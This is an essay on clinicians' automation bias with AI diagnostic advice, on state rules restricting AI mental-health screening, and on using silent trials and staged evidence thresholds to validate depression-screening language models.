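Many experiments have studied automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's answer, but most of them concern X-rays and physical illness. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

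That experiment had no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors the suggestions caused. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Adding an image of what the model had focused on did not clearly reduce this loss, although regulators often look to explanations as a safeguard.

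The closest study to mental-health screening, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), was about treatment. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant, sometimes with a program's recommendation. The recommendations did not significantly improve agreement with a panel of experts, and wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation made the choices significantly worse. A fluent paragraph from a language model about a patient's low mood is that kind of explanation.

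Training physicians to use AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They randomly assigned the physicians to see language-model advice either without deliberate errors or with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small, and physicians may take less care with invented patients than with their own.

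Asking clinicians to commit to a view before they see the AI's answer is the obvious remedy for overreliance, but it can also lead them to dismiss good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to record a provisional reading before the AI's answer appeared. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were no slower, which weakens the usual objection from busy clinics that this step takes too long.

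Clinicians may also gain little from a tool that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without access. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Apparently, the physicians with access often did not use the model's answers or did not believe them.

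A clinician can accept some wrong results and reject some right ones. These errors don't cancel out, and a clinic can't tell which has happened by counting how often its staff override the tool. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with language models' depression scores. Mental-health clinicians might do better than radiologists because they can ask the patient another question, or worse because no later scan will show that they were wrong.

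### The case against restriction

Strict rules also harm people, but those people are harder to count because they never use the tool. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting SB 903, acknowledges that nearly one-third of Californians live where there are too few mental-health providers. Requiring a clinician to assess everyone protects patients who can see one but may leave the others with no assessment.

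Human clinicians also miss many cases of depression. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009) pooled studies covering more than 50,000 patients and found that general practitioners identified about 50% of people with depression and correctly ruled it out in about 81% of those without it. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients were depressed, doctors with that accuracy would identify about 500 of them and wrongly diagnose about 1,700 others. The tool with 88% sensitivity and specificity would identify 880 and wrongly flag 1,080.

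The 88% figures are a strong argument for screening, but a weaker one for screening with a language model, because they come from asking people directly about nine symptoms, which a paper form can do. When models had to infer depression from conversations that never asked about symptoms, one of the best found 28% of cases. Doctors in the pooled studies also did better when researchers followed them over several months instead of judging them on one visit, which makes the comparison less favorable to the tool.

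Specialists also disagree with each other. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Regier, Narrow and colleagues reported in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. Their agreement was 0.28 for major depression and 0.67 for PTSD, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These clinicians used ordinary interviews, and structured ones are more consistent. Still, clinicians would fail a rule that rejects a tool for disagreeing with a clinician one time in five.

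Screening by software may also bring in people who would never have telephoned a clinic. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*, compared English talking-therapy services that adopted the Limbic Access chatbot with similar services that didn't. Referrals rose 15% at services with the chatbot and 6% at those without it, and the increase was larger among ethnic-minority patients. This suggests that some people prefer to begin with a machine, but the company's own researchers did the study, the services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and more referrals don't show that more patients recovered.

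Finally, patients are already asking chatbots. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, reports that chatbot use has grown rapidly over two years, with more and more people seeking mental-health advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) attributes this partly to an overburdened care system, although it is mainly concerned with people relying on AI without clinical oversight. Illinois law prevents a psychologist from obtaining a score from a tested tool but can't prevent a client from bringing in an answer from an untested one, which is worse evidence.

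That objection is strong against the Illinois clause on mental states, which treats validated and unvalidated tools alike. It is much weaker against a rule like SB 903's, which would have let a clinician use the result after reviewing it. It also does not justify letting software act alone, because patients can ignore a chatbot they consult at home but cannot ignore a program that has closed their referral.

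The clearest advantage of the Illinois approach is that a regulator can enforce it. An inspector can find out whether a practice uses a transcript-scoring tool, but can't easily find out whether a clinician who clicked "approve" had thought about the patient. This matters because clinicians in experiments are poor at catching wrong advice. A legislature could keep most of the advantage by banning such tools until they pass a specified test, and a clinic can adopt the same rule without waiting for a law.

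### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a tool produces results for real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the results. Patients get their usual care, and researchers later compare the tool's results with the truth. This shows how the tool performs with the clinic's own patients, microphones and forms, without letting its errors harm anyone.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why a clinic shouldn't skip a silent trial. A Toronto children's hospital tested a model that identified infants with a blocked kidney from ultrasound images. The model's AUC, a measure of how well a tool ranks people, was 0.90 on the earlier data but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC recovered to between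 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A language model developed on clean research transcripts could fail similarly on automatic transcripts from a noisy consulting room.

For depression screening, a clinic could run the trial like this:

1. It asks patients for consent, and tells them that a program will score their words and that their clinician won't see the score.
2. It fixes the model, the instructions and the cut-off, and stores each result with the date.
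3. The clinician sees the patient as usual and records whether he or she thinks the patient is depressed.
4. Within a few days, an interviewer who knows neither answer gives the patient a structured clinical interview.
5. The researchers compare all three.

The secrecy needs two exceptions. If a patient writes that they intend to kill themselves, staff must see the message at once. And the interviewer should tell the clinician about any disorder the interview reveals, so that participants benefit from taking part.

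Interviews are the main expense, so a clinic may want to interview everyone the tool flags but only a few of the others. Suppose 2,000 patients take part, 200 of them depressed, and the tool flags 392 people, 176 of them correctly. It clears the other 1,608, of whom 24 are depressed. If the clinic interviews all 392 and a random quarter of the 1,608, it should find about six missed cases, but by chance it could easily find as few as two or as many as 13. Multiplying by four gives a total of eight to 52 missed cases, so even after nearly 800 interviews the tool's sensitivity, the most important number, could be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Clinics that use the same version of a tool should therefore pool their trials.

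The clinician's own record in step 3 lets the clinic count the cases that the tool finds and its clinicians miss, which the tool's sensitivity alone doesn't show. If doctors miss 500 of 1,000 depressed people and the tool's mistakes are independent of theirs, it would find 440 of the 500. It would also flag about 880 healthy people whom the doctors had correctly cleared, or two false alarms for each extra case. But the mistakes probably do overlap, since a patient who seems to be coping may fool both. If the tool found only 100 of the 500 and still raised 880 false alarms, there would be almost nine for each extra case, and few clinics would want it.

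### When to loosen the rules

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will behave once they see the results, or whether patients will be better off. Each move to a looser level therefore needs its own evidence. No regulator has set thresholds for these moves. The ones in this table are judgments, and a clinic could reasonably make them stricter.

| Move | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
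| From research to hidden results on the clinic's patients | Sensitivity and specificity of one fixed version, measured against clinical interviews in similar people |
| From hidden results to showing them after the clinician has recorded a view | A silent trial in which the sensitivity is very unlikely to be below 80%, the tool beats the PHQ-9 on the same patients, no group does much worse, and the tool finds cases the clinicians missed |
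| From showing results afterwards to showing them beforehand | A randomized comparison in which clinicians who see the result first reject wrong results as often as those who see it last |
| From informing clinicians to ordering the waiting list | Evidence that the tool predicts urgency, and a trial in which people it places lower in the queue do no worse than under the old order |
| From the waiting list to acting without a clinician | A randomized trial in which patients do better than with usual care and no more of them come to harm or get treatment they don't need |

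The comparison with the PHQ-9 matters because the questionnaire is free and clinicians have known its weaknesses for 25 years. A model that is only as accurate adds cost, privacy risk and uncertainty. A conversation of equal accuracy would still be a gain in a clinic whose patients can't or won't fill in a form.

"Much worse" must also be defined as a number. With 100 depressed people in each of two groups, chance can produce a difference in sensitivity of about nine percentage points, so a trial of that size can rule out only larger gaps. A clinic that wants to protect a small minority will therefore need data from many other clinics. If it can't get those data, it should keep giving that group the ordinary questionnaire and tell its clinicians that nobody knows how well the tool works for these patients.

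A clinic can test whether clinicians reject wrong results by including cases with known answers in a training session, such as recorded interviews paired with deliberately false scores. It should not plant false scores in real patients' records. Clinicians will be more careful when they know they are being tested, so a good performance is only mildly reassuring. If they perform poorly even then, the clinic has good reason not to proceed.

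Patient outcomes are the hardest evidence to collect. If one person in 1,000 attempts suicide each year, a one-year trial with 5,000 patients per group would have about five attempts in each, far too few to detect a difference. Smaller trials have to rely on symptoms after six months, time to first treatment, and how many people without the disorder start a drug for it. The DISCOVER trial measured outcomes like these and found that automated feedback made no difference, so a developer who wants software to act alone starts with little supporting evidence.

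On the evidence available in December 2026, a clinic could defend running a silent trial of a current model. If the trial goes well, the clinic could also defend showing results to clinicians who have already recorded their own view. The looser levels would need studies that nobody seems to have done with language models. In Illinois, psychologists may not be able to run even the silent trial, because a model that secretly scores their clients' words is still detecting mental states. The Act blocks the research that could show whether its strictest clause is still necessary, unless a study can be kept legally separate from therapy.

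After every update, the tool's results are hidden from clinicians again until the new version has been checked. A clinic that has kept its trial conversations, with the patients' consent, can do this quickly by running the new version on them and comparing its answers with the interviews already done for the trial. This check will show whether the cut-off has shifted, but not whether the clinic's patients have changed since the trial.
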